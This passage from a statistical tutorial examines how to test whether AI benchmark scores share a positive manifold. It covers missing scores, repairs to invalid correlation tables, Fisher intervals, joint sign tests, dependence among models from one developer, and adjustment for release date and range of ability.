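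For more than three benchmarks, checking the determinant is not enough, and the standard test uses eigenvalues. These are the variances of the principal components when every benchmark has a variance of 1. A variance is an average of squares, so a negative eigenvalue means that the correlation table is impossible. In the example, suppose we scale the scores on each benchmark to a variance of 1, then subtract each model's scores on benchmarks 2 and 3 from its score on benchmark 1. The table implies that the result has a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0.2 = −0.4. The three eigenvalues are 2.32, 0.90 and −0.22. Someone who overlooked the negative one would report that the first component captures 77% of the variance and the second 30%, which add up to more than 100%.

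Statistical software can repair such tables. *The nearest correlation matrix* (Higham, 2013) describes how to find the valid table with the smallest total squared difference from the original. The Personality Project's *cor.smooth* replaces negative eigenvalues with tiny positive ones and rebuilds the table. Higham's method changes correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.77, 0.77 and 0.18, while *cor.smooth* changes them to 0.76, 0.76 and 0.15. Both methods weaken the two strong correlations, which may have been accurate.

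A repair can even change a correlation's sign. If the third correlation were −0.05, the nearest valid table would have 0.07 in its place, and a battery with one negative correlation would seem to have a positive manifold. Researchers should count signs before any repair and keep the repaired table for methods that need one, such as factor analysis. P-values and confidence intervals are no longer valid after a repair, so the software package described in easystats' *cor smooth* deletes them when it smooths a table.

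### When strong correlations force others to be positive

The limits also tell us when a correlation has to be positive. Suppose all the scores come from the same models, and r₁₂ and r₁₃ are both positive. Then r₂₃ must be positive if its lower limit is above zero, which means that r₁₂r₁₃ is larger than the square root in the formula. Squaring both sides gives

$$r_{12}^2r_{13}^2 > 1 - r_{12}^2 - r_{13}^2 + r_{12}^2r_{13}^2, \quad\text{so}\quad r_{12}^2 + r_{13}^2 > 1.$$

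If the two correlations are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71.

So the signs in a table are not separate pieces of evidence. If one benchmark in a battery of 12 correlates above 0.71 with each of the other 11, the remaining 55 correlations must be positive. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's battery was 0.73, so many of their 66 positive signs were probably guaranteed by others. Weaker correlations make a positive sign likely without guaranteeing it. If we know only r₁₂ and r₁₃, the expected value of r₂₃ is their product, as *when is correlation transitive* also proves. For example, if both are 0.5, the expected value of r₂₃ is 0.25.

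This rule can give the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks that share no models, but only if their correlations with a third benchmark would both hold in one common group of models. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, explore inferences of this kind for variables from different studies. For example, an old benchmark and a new one might each correlate at 0.9 with a third that has stayed in use throughout. Models released several years apart may well not form one common group, and the contradictory table above shows that the correlations can then take any values.

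### Filling in the missing scores

A third method is to predict the missing scores and calculate correlations from the completed table. The simplest version fills each benchmark's empty cells with its average score, which usually pulls correlations towards zero because the filled-in scores do not vary with scores on other benchmarks. More sophisticated versions base their predictions on the correlations among the observed scores, and they tend to push correlations away from zero.

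Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed a predictor of this kind, called BenchPress, so that developers would not have to run every benchmark on every model. They assumed that a few numbers are enough to describe each model and each benchmark. With two factors, a model has two strengths, a benchmark has two loadings, and the prediction is the sum of each strength multiplied by the matching loading. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them with different numbers of factors, and found that two factors gave the smallest errors. The finished version of BenchPress also includes an overall level for each model and each benchmark, and its median error on hidden scores is 4.6 points.

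This is good evidence that benchmark scores have a lot in common, but weaker evidence that models differ in only two ways. A third factor would require estimating 217 more numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, from about 2,600 scores. Even if a third ability exists, adding a factor for it could easily make the predictions worse, because there is too little data to estimate it well.

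Zeng and Papailiopoulos then filled in the whole table with two factors and calculated its first principal component, which mostly separates strong models from weak ones. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and the loadings are fairly even, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097 (equal loadings would be 0.087). However, 8,568 of the 11,172 scores in that table are predictions. When they checked only the observed scores for each benchmark, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the models' positions on the component.

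There are only two exceptions, and both could be due to chance. They disappear in the filled-in table, as we should expect, because predictions from two factors leave out measurement noise and whatever is specific to a benchmark. Predicted scores therefore follow the common pattern more closely than real ones. If every score were predicted from a single factor, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

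The same thing can happen with C's missing arithmetic score. Reading and coding look like about equally good predictors, since they correlate with arithmetic at 0.85 and 0.80 in the other four models. Predicting from reading gives 50, which happens to be correct. Predicting from coding gives 90, which puts C exactly on the line that relates arithmetic to coding and raises their correlation to 0.88. That is further from the true 0.57 than the 0.80 we get by leaving C out.

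Even the figure of 131 is not a test for a positive manifold. The check is not fully independent of the predictions, because the models' positions on the component come from the filled-in table. More importantly, two benchmarks can both correlate positively with a component and negatively with each other, so all 8,778 pairs of the 133 benchmarks would need checking. The benchmarks also include one scored by edit distance, where lower is better. Unless Zeng and Papailiopoulos reversed its scores, it should have been an exception to the positive correlations, and its agreement with the rest in the filled-in table would be a warning sign.

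Multiple imputation avoids some of the false neatness. The researcher fills in the table many times, drawing each missing score at random from its plausible values, and reports how much the correlations vary between the completed tables. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) present a tool that could supply these draws, because it gives a probability distribution for each empty cell. They trained it partly on tables in which the chance of a gap depends on the missing value, and tested it on data that included a version of the BenchPress table. However, they tested how well it predicts scores, which doesn't guarantee that correlations calculated from its draws would be accurate.

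### Fitting a statistical model to the observed scores

The fourth treatment estimates the factors directly from the observed scores, without treating predictions as data. Epoch AI has used a simple version to compare about 200 models on around 40 benchmarks. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where capability is close to difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. The method can't be used to look for a positive manifold, because it assumes that expected scores on all benchmarks rise with the same number, which builds in positive correlations. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number is an oversimplification.

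The method in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) allows several factors, so correlations can be negative. It also gives a margin of error for each estimate, but it assumes that every cell is equally likely to be filled, independently of the others. Public benchmark tables violate this assumption, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos say of their own data, because popular models mostly have scores on popular benchmarks.

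None of the four treatments corrects for developers choosing not to publish some scores. For counting how many correlations are positive or negative, pairwise-complete correlations are probably the best starting point, because they need no assumption about the number of factors and each one can be traced to particular models. Complete cases are a useful check. Filled-in scores are better for predicting a model's missing scores than for deciding whether benchmarks correlate.

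### Pearson's r, ranks and the logit transform

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but percentage scores often follow a curve. Suppose five models score 50, 80, 90, 95 and 99 on an easy benchmark and 1, 4, 8, 16 and 50 on a hard one. The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but r is only 0.65 because the weaker models differ mostly on the easy benchmark and the best two differ mostly on the hard one.

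Rank correlation replaces each score with its position in the order and then applies the same formula, which gives 1 in this example. It works well when the relationship is curved or when one or two extreme models dominate the result. But the difference between 99.1 and 99.2 can count as much as the difference between 20 and 60, so rank correlation should not be used where most models are nearly tied. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares model rankings, started with 56 benchmarks and excluded eight whose rankings were unreliable. Four left too little room to separate the models, and the other four failed a comparison with published results meant to catch rankings driven by answer format instead of ability.

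The logit transform retains information about how far apart scores are, but stretches the scale near 0 and 100. It replaces a percentage s with log(s/(100 − s)), so the step from 90 to 99 becomes about six times as large as the one from 50 to 60. In the example, it also brings Pearson's r to almost exactly 1. It suits percentages near either end of the scale, and ratings with no upper limit don't need it. On multiple-choice tests, it makes sense to correct for guessing first.

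The logit of 100% is infinite, so researchers have to replace perfect scores with something slightly lower. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, 29 correct answers have a logit of 3.4. If we replace 100% with 99.9%, a perfect score has a logit of 6.9. Going from 29 to 30 correct answers then raises the logit more than going from 15 to 29 does. Ranks are safer than logits on short benchmarks with many perfect scores.

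These choices affect the size of a correlation more than its sign. If two benchmarks put the models in the same order, Pearson's r is positive on any scale that preserves that order. The sign can depend on the formula only if the benchmarks order some models differently, and usually only if the correlation is weak or a few extreme models dominate it. Calculating both Pearson's r and the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks shows where the signs disagree, and the scores for those pairs are worth plotting.

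### What to report

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, reports its gaps well, though it has few. It is missing 232 outputs (1.15%), all from three of its 18 models. The paper gives the number missing for each model and says that two models missed some scenarios entirely. It then repeats the ranking using only the scenarios that every model completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stay the same, but seven models in the middle change places.

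A study of correlations needs to report the number of models scored on both benchmarks (n) for every pair, ideally in a second table with the same layout as the correlation table. An average n is not enough, because the pairs with the fewest models are most likely to have the wrong sign. The study should also list the pairs with no shared models, or with fewer than a minimum set in advance. These pairs have no usable correlation, so they are not evidence for a positive manifold. If eight benchmarks form 28 pairs and six have no shared models, the most a researcher can report is that all 22 measurable correlations are positive.

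A report should give the complete-case result alongside the pairwise one, with its own n, even if only a handful of models remain. If a correlation is positive in one and negative in the other, readers need to know which models the complete-case analysis left out and why their scores were missing. Reporting the smallest eigenvalue of the pairwise table before any repair also helps, as does stating how many scores, if any, were predicted rather than measured.

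## Judging the signs when few models were tested

A correlation calculated from only a few models can easily have the wrong sign. Krakauer's definition includes any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, but scores from five models can be positively correlated even when the two benchmarks are unrelated or negatively related across models in general.

Statisticians treat the tested models as a sample from a larger population, and call the correlation in that population the true correlation. For human tests, the population might be all adults in a country, but there is no agreed population of AI models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model settings from one leaderboard, found positive correlations for all 66 pairs among 12 benchmarks, and limited the conclusions to models on that leaderboard. Someone who only wants to describe the models they tested can just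 report the signs of the correlations. But most claims about a positive manifold are meant to cover other models too, so they need a margin of error.

### An interval for one correlation

Correlations cannot exceed 1, so estimates of a high correlation can fall further below the true value than above it. The statistician Ronald Fisher converted the correlation, r, to a different scale, z, on which the spread of the estimates is about the same whatever the true correlation is. We calculate the interval on that scale and convert it back to r.

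Take r = 0.82, the average correlation in Krakauer's battery, and suppose it came from five models. The first step is to convert it:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.82}{0.18} \approx 1.157$$

The standard error of z, which is the typical size of its sampling error, depends only on the number of models:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

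A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 1.157 − 1.386 = −0.229 to 1.157 + 1.386 = 2.543. To convert each limit back, we use

$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

which gives an interval from −0.23 to 0.99. If we repeated the study with many fresh samples of models, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true correlation. This one is compatible with a slightly negative correlation and with an almost perfect positive one.

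With five models, r has to reach 0.88 to differ significantly from zero in a two-sided 5% test. None of the three correlations among the invented benchmarks (0.85, 0.70 and 0.57) is that high. With 20 models, the interval around 0.82 narrows to 0.59–0.93, and r has to reach only 0.44. With 100 models, the interval is 0.74–0.88 and the threshold is 0.20.

The formula assumes that the models are independent and that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Scores bunched near 0% or 100% violate the second assumption, so the interval is only a guide, especially when n is small. A bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution. It draws a new set of models at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates r. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much r varies.

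In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cell biology, scores on multiple-choice and open-answer questions correlate at 0.94 across 11 models. The bootstrap interval is 0.84 to 0.99 and Fisher's formula gives 0.77 to 0.98, so the correlation is clearly positive by either method. Among the four proprietary models alone, the correlation is only 0.21, but Fisher's interval runs from −0.94 to 0.97, so the true value could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

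The benchmark has 6,077 questions drawn from 1,080 scientific papers, but the large number of questions does not make up for the small number of models. As *OmniVCBench* points out, resampling the source papers shows how much the result depends on which papers were chosen, but the number of independent models is still 11.

### Real patterns that fail the rule

Suppose the true correlation between every pair of benchmarks is 0.3, so that the positive manifold is real but weak. On Fisher's scale 0.3 becomes 0.31, and with 20 models the standard error is 0.24. Zero is then about 1.3 standard errors below the true value, so an estimate will be negative roughly one time in ten (9% by an exact calculation). Eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, so we should expect two or three negative estimates. This battery would usually fail the all-positive rule, even though every true correlation is positive.

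With five models, the chance of a negative estimate rises to 28% for each pair, and a table would have nearly eight negative signs on average. With 100 models, the chance drops to about 0.1% for each pair, and only about one table in 30 would have any negative signs. A negative sign from a small study is therefore weak evidence against a positive manifold, but one from a large study needs explaining.

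### Meaningless patterns that pass it

A table can also pass the rule by luck, and this is more likely than the number of pairs suggests. The correlations share models and benchmarks, so their signs are not independent. If 28 signs were independent coin tosses, they would all come up positive only about once in 268 million (2²⁸) tries.

In the extreme case, a study tests only two models. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 1 if the same model scores higher on both and −1 if each model scores higher on one. With eight benchmarks, all 28 correlations are positive exactly when one model scores higher on all eight. If the benchmarks are unrelated and each model is equally likely to score higher on each one, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128.

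A third model makes all-positive correlations much less likely to arise by chance. In Thurstone's picture of tests as arrows, three models put all the arrows in one plane, because subtracting each test's average leaves only two dimensions. The correlations are all positive only if the eight arrows fit within a quarter turn. Any of the eight can come first, going clockwise, and the other seven must then land in the quarter turn after it. If the scores are normally distributed, the probability is 8 × (1/4)⁷, or 1 in 2,048. It falls further with more models.

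Even five independent models are very unlikely to produce 28 positive correlations from eight unrelated benchmarks. A more likely error is that one or two of the signs are wrong. If a pair's true correlation is −0.2, the measured correlation will be positive 35% of the time with five models, 19% of the time with 20, and 2% of the time with 100. The chance is higher if strong correlations elsewhere in the table force that sign to be positive. An all-positive table from a few models is good evidence that the benchmarks have something in common, but it does little to rule out exceptions.

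### How strict the rule should be

Human testing has the same problem, even in large studies. The Clearer Thinking study of 62 cognitive tests had 3,691 participants, but each took only six or seven tests, chosen at random (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024, *What's really true about intelligence and IQ?*). As a result, roughly 40 people took each pair of tests. If the true correlation between two tests were zero, estimates from 40 people would commonly fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3.

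The study's 44 negative correlations, out of 1,891, had an average size of only 0.07, well within sampling error. *If you are good at one intelligence task...* (2024), the same researchers' separate write-up of the correlations, reports that even the test with the weakest links to the others had an average correlation of 0.18. If its 61 true correlations were all 0.18, about eight of the estimates would still be negative. The 44 negative correlations could easily be small positive ones that sampling error pushed below zero, although this does not prove that they are.

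Researchers could apply at least three standards to such a table.

| Standard | With few models | The 62 human tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is above zero | Weak but real patterns often fail | Fail |
| Every interval is above zero | Almost every battery fails | Almost certainly fail |
| No correlation is clearly negative | Almost every battery passes | Probably pass |

Krakauer's definition uses the first standard. It is simple and anyone can check it, but it gives a sign based on five models the same weight as one based on 500.

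The second standard is the right one for claiming that every true correlation is positive, but meeting it takes many models when correlations are weak. Krakauer found one correlation of 0.04, and it would take about 1,700 independent models for a correlation that small to pass even a one-sided test.

A researcher could pass the third standard simply by testing very few models, because with five models a correlation has to be below −0.88 to count as clearly negative. The standard also needs a correction for the number of pairs, because a table of 1,891 correlations will contain some clearly negative ones by chance if many of the true values are near zero.

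People often use "positive manifold" more loosely than any of these definitions. Kearns, for example, describes Burnell and colleagues' correlations among language-model tests, which averaged 0.56, as a "largely positive" manifold. The description is reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean that every correlation was positive.

Sorting the pairs into clearly positive, clearly negative and undecided is more informative than giving a single verdict. The all-positive rule could reject both a battery with 20 clearly positive pairs and 8 undecided ones and a battery with 27 clearly positive pairs and 1 clearly negative one. Testing more models might settle whether all the pairs in the first battery are positive, but it would probably confirm the exception in the second.

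### Testing all the signs together

To claim at the 5% level that all 28 true correlations are positive, a researcher only needs each correlation to pass an ordinary one-sided 5% test of whether it is above zero. This claim doesn't require the usual correction for running many tests, which would lower the threshold for each correlation to 0.05/28, or about 0.2%.

This is because the researcher makes a single claim, and only if every test passes. If the claim is false, at least one pair has a true correlation of zero or less. That pair has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, and requiring the other 27 to pass as well can only lower the chance of a false claim. The argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so it works even though the correlations come from the same models.

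Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, apply it to the question of whether several unknown quantities are all above zero. One of their examples is a product that must meet several safety standards to be acceptable.

The correction is necessary for a different claim, that at least one correlation is positive, because every test is another chance to be wrong. Rubin (2026) explains in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that when there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. For 28 tests, that is 76%. The same applies to a claim that at least one correlation is negative, so the third standard needs a correction.

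The joint test has low power, meaning that it often fails when the claim is true. With 20 models and every true correlation at 0.5, each pair has about a 75% chance of passing, but all 28 pairs will seldom pass together. Failing the test therefore does not show that any correlation is negative. Saikali and Berger describe more powerful versions, but these can't be assumed to work here because they require independent estimates, and correlations from the same score table are dependent.

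The test is easy to apply by hand. If all pairs have the same n, a table passes when its smallest correlation does. In Ilić and Gignac's battery, the smallest of the 66 correlations was 0.35. With 591 independent models, anything above about 0.07 would pass. A correlation of 0.35 would pass with as few as 24, so their result holds even if the 591 models are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Every correlation in Zhu's battery would have to be above about 0.17 to pass. Zhu reports that almost every pair is strongly positive, so the battery would probably pass too, if the models are independent enough.

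When pairs of benchmarks have different numbers of models, each correlation needs its own threshold, and the smallest correlation may not be the one with the weakest evidence of a positive sign. For example, a correlation of 0.6 across five models falls below its threshold, while 0.3 across 50 models exceeds its threshold.

### Why models from one developer are not independent cases

Fisher's formula treats every model as independent evidence. But models from one developer often share training data, methods and staff, so the fifth model from one company adds less evidence than the first model from another. If the company's methods happen to produce strong scores on two benchmarks, all five of its models will score well on both.

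Across the original five invented models, the interval around the 0.57 correlation between arithmetic and coding runs from −0.63 to 0.97. Adding three copies of each model narrows it to 0.16 to 0.81, which excludes zero even though the copies add no new evidence. Removing near-duplicates takes care of the copies, but models that are related without being copies can still make the interval too narrow, though to a lesser degree.

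*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike models are by checking how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, after allowing for other features such as accuracy.

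The gap between 42% and 13% is much larger than the effect of sharing a company, so models from different companies are also far from independent. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures, so grouping models by developer removes only part of the dependence.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) converted this into a single "effective" number of models for 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and the paper calculated that the 17 had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. That number is useful for combining the models' answers by vote, but we can't simply put n = 3 into Fisher's formula, because models can get the same questions wrong and still differ in how their scores on one benchmark relate to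 their scores on another.

We can still put rough limits on how large a correlation must be to differ significantly from zero. Suppose a study has 20 models, five from each of four developers. If the models are fully independent, r has to reach 0.44 in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each developer's five models are effectively identical, there are only four cases, and r has to reach 0.95. The right threshold is somewhere between these values, and we can estimate it by bootstrapping whole developers.

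### Resampling whole developers

The first step is to put every model into a group, using a rule written down before anyone looks at the correlations. For example, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) puts two models in the same family if they come from the same organisation and share a series name. It fixed this rule before calculating any correlations.

For proprietary models, grouping by developer is usually safer than grouping by family, because a developer's different series may share data and methods. For open models, descent can matter more than who developed them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture, from various companies and non-profits, and sorted them into six trees, each descended from one original model. Grouping these by developer would put models from the same tree into different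 groups.

Two models can also be connected without any public information showing it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A researcher who finds a pair like that should probably put both models in one group, even if their labels differ.

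The bootstrap then works on groups instead of single models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes the procedure clearly, though its families are test scenarios, 20 in all, and not models. Applied to developers, it goes like this:

1. Draw as many developers as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every model from each developer drawn, and count a developer's models twice if it was drawn twice.
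3. Calculate the whole correlation table from these models, so that every pair of benchmarks uses the same draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and for each pair take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of r as the limits of a 95% interval.

For the joint test, the 5th percentile must be above zero for every pair. In a table with many gaps, some draws will leave a pair with too few different models to calculate r. *Beyond Detection* leaves out draws with undefined results. A correlation study can do the same, but it should report how many it left out, since a pair whose correlation is often undefined depends on very few developers.

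Confidence intervals usually get wider when related cases are resampled together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampled 200 groups of related comparisons instead of 1,200 single comparisons, and its intervals became 11 to 27% wider. Grouping models by developer could easily widen intervals more than that, because there are so few developers and some have many models.

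Krakauer's 39 models come from only seven organisations. Anthropic has 11, OpenAI 10, Google 8, Meta 5, DeepSeek and Mistral 2 each, and DeepMind 1. DeepMind belongs to Google, so there are arguably only six. If a bootstrap resampled the seven organisations, about a third of the draws would contain no OpenAI models. A bootstrap with so few groups is unstable, and its intervals tend to be too narrow. It can help detect a fragile result, but it isn't enough to fully confirm a strong one.

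A simpler check, better suited to small studies, is to leave out one developer at a time and recalculate the table. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) did something similar when it tested predictions of benchmark scores on five model families, holding out each in turn. The largest family had 58 or 59 models and the others about 20 each. In a correlation study, if a correlation turns negative when one company's models are left out, its positive sign depends on those models, and the report should name the company.

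Another option is a statistical model that estimates separate correlations between and within groups. Linguists use such models because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor, much as related AI models do. In one example, *Computational Typology* (2025) estimates a correlation of 0.50 between two grammatical features at the level of single languages, but with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. Separating the two levels makes the question clearer but cannot make up for a lack of data.

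### What different numbers of models can support

In the table below, n is the number of independent models. For a study with several models per developer, the appropriate n is therefore smaller than the total number of models tested. The calculations assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed.

| n | 95% interval if r = 0.82 | Smallest r that passes a one-sided 5% test | Chance that a true correlation of 0.3 comes out negative | What the signs can support |
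|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.23 to 0.99 | 0.81 | 28% | An all-positive table suggests that the benchmarks have something in common, but few individual signs are reliable |
| 10 | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.55 | 18% | Strong correlations are probably positive; weak ones could have either sign |
| 20 | 0.59 to 0.93 | 0.38 | 9% | Moderate correlations are probably positive; a few negative estimates near zero are no surprise |
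| 50 | 0.70 to 0.89 | 0.24 | 2% | A claim that every correlation is positive is realistic if none is weak |
| 100 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.1% | The same claim is realistic unless some correlations are close to zero; a clearly negative one needs explaining |

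## Allowing for release date, model size and range of ability

Newer models usually score higher than older ones on almost every benchmark, and larger models usually score higher than smaller ones. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly across models of different ages and sizes, even if the only connection is that both improve with release date or size. Testing more models helps estimate the correlation more precisely but doesn't show what causes it.

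### How a shared trend creates correlation

Suppose release date explains half of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, and the remaining variance in one is uncorrelated with the remaining variance in the other. Each benchmark then correlates with date at √0.5, or about 0.71. The benchmarks are correlated with each other only through date, so their correlation is √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5.

In general, if date explains shares R₁² and R₂² of the variance and both scores rise over time, the trend alone produces a correlation of

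$$r = \sqrt{R_1^2 \times R_2^2}$$

Shares of 80% and 20% give a correlation of 0.4, and two shares of 10% give 0.1. The correlation is positive whenever both scores rise over time, so benchmarks whose scores all improve have a positive manifold even if they are otherwise unrelated. Twelve such benchmarks with shares of one half would have 66 correlations of 0.5, and their first principal component would capture 54% of the variance, both within the normal range for human test scores.

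Release date and model size can realistically account for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. Zhu used little more than these two factors to predict scores on four benchmarks of practical work, such as banking tasks. The predictions explained 46% of the variance among models left out of the fitting.

### How the range of ability changes r

A correlation also depends on how widely the tested models differ. If we keep only models with similar scores on one benchmark, the points scatter around the line as much as before, but the line covers a shorter stretch, so r falls. Let R be the correlation in the full group, and let S and s be the standard deviations of that benchmark's scores in the full and the narrower group. The correlation in the narrower group is then

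$$r = \frac{R\,(s/S)}{\sqrt{1-R^2+R^2(s/S)^2}}$$

With R = 0.8 and half the spread, the formula gives 0.4/√0.52, or about 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it gives 0.32. Including a few very old or very small models can therefore turn a moderate correlation into a strong one by widening the spread. The Personality Project's *rangeCorrection* uses the same formula to estimate R from r.

The formula never changes a correlation's sign, but it holds only if the relationship is a straight line with even scatter and selection depends on just one of the two variables (Gross and Fleischman, *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*). A sample of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) doesn't meet the selection condition, because a model usually gets into such a sample by being good at many things.

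Selecting on both benchmarks can reverse the sign. If two benchmarks have equal spreads, their correlation depends on how much models vary in the sum of the two scores and in the difference between them:

$$r = \frac{V_{\text{sum}} - V_{\text{difference}}}{V_{\text{sum}} + V_{\text{difference}}}$$

Here V is a variance. When r is 0.8, the sum has nine times the variance of the difference. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping only models with similar sums doesn't change the variance of the differences. Halving the standard deviation of the sums therefore cuts their variance from 9 to 2.25 times that of the differences, and r falls to 0.38. At a third of the original standard deviation r is zero, and at a quarter it is −0.28. The correlation becomes negative because, among models of nearly equal overall strength, one that is better at mathematics has to be worse at something else.

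A negative correlation among frontier models is therefore weak evidence against a positive manifold in models generally. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) reports the same contrast in real scores, where two benchmarks often agree closely across a wide range of models but poorly across the few at the top.

Benchmarks also lose range near their ceiling, which lowers r because the real differences between models shrink faster than the random error does. If both shrank in proportion, r would not change. On a benchmark of 100 questions, random error has a standard deviation of 5 points for a model that gets half of them right and about 2 points for one that gets 95% right. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in the middle of the scale and 2 points near the top, random error's share of the variance grows from 20% to over 50%. A perfect correlation with an error-free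 benchmark would then be measured as 0.89 in the middle and 0.68 near the top.

Benchmarks differ greatly in how far they separate the same models, even well below the ceiling. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models that grade other models' answers. Their scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on one test and 60.4 on another. On the first test, small differences in score produced large changes in rank.

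### Epoch AI's correlations

Epoch AI has published a table of rank correlations between popular benchmarks and acknowledges how much they depend on range. Every pair of benchmarks has at least five models in common. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also swaps the category medians once, giving 0.79 for pairs from different categories and 0.68 for pairs from the same category. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the number of benchmarks as 15, which makes 105 pairs, and confirms that the higher median is for pairs from the same category. A median of 0.73 cannot establish a positive manifold, and neither can the category medians, because some pairs could still be negatively correlated.

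Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more highly with each other when each has been run on models released over many years. Its example is METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The models tested on it range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. By contrast, Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

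The trend may also explain why the medians within and across categories are so close. Epoch AI doesn't report how much of each benchmark's variance date explains. If it were half, removing the trend with the partial correlation formula given below would lower the within-category median from 0.79 to 0.58 and the across-category median from 0.68 to 0.36. This calculation is rough, because the figures are medians of rank correlations, but it shows how a strong trend can hide differences between categories. Epoch AI takes the similarity of the medians as grounds for rating models on a single scale of capability. That seems reasonable for comparing models across several years, but less so for models released in the same month.

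### Four ways to adjust, and what each can remove by mistake

**Regressing scores on date.** The usual method fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlates what is left over. Suppose the five invented models came out one a year, in the order A to E. The lines rise by 14 points a year in arithmetic, 9 in reading and 3 in coding, and leave these remainders:

| Model | Year | Arithmetic | Reading | Coding |
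|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −11 | −7 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 4 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Allowing for release date changes the correlation between arithmetic and reading from 0.85 to −0.69, and that between arithmetic and coding from 0.57 to −0.25. The correlation between reading and coding falls from 0.70 to 0.46 and is the only one that stays positive. The −0.69 is not good evidence that arithmetic and reading are opposed. Date explains 98% of the variance in arithmetic, so the remainders are at most 4 points, and a little measurement error could produce them. Each variable removed also reduces the number of models in Fisher's formula by one, so the interval around −0.69 runs from −0.99 to 0.81.

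Zhu applied this method to 12 benchmarks and 96 model settings. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance explained by three factors, and for 59.6% after the effect of release date was removed from the scores. The bootstrap interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so its size is very uncertain. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24.1 points. These figures measure the factor's dominance, which can decrease while all 66 correlations stay positive.

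Zhu points out that regressing scores on release date can remove real progress along with the trend, because later models have better data, algorithms and training. A straight-line fit can also remove too little, leaving some of the trend behind if scores rose slowly and then quickly. The same cautions apply to Krakauer's detrended results.

**Partial correlation.** For Pearson's r, this gives the same answer as correlating the remainders, but needs only three correlations. With d for date, or any other variable we want to hold constant, it is

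$$r_{12\cdot d} = \frac{r_{12}-r_{1d}\,r_{2d}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1d}^2)(1-r_{2d}^2)}}$$

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether models that process different languages in similar ways are better at carrying skills from one language to another. Larger models tend to process languages more similarly and to transfer skills better, so the study controls for the logarithm of parameter count. It also checks whether the correlation holds within model families.

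The choice of what to control for matters more than the formula. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines how well models do on data unlike their training data. It first controls for their performance on familiar data, which it calls a "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)" source of correlation. That makes sense for studying what remains once overall quality is set aside, but overall quality is what a study of the positive manifold examines.

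Controlling for the battery's own average would make a positive manifold impossible. If we standardise the scores and remove the part of each benchmark that the average predicts, each model's remainders add up to zero. A model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must therefore have a negative remainder on another, so some correlations must be negative. A capability index built from the same benchmarks would cause nearly the same problem.

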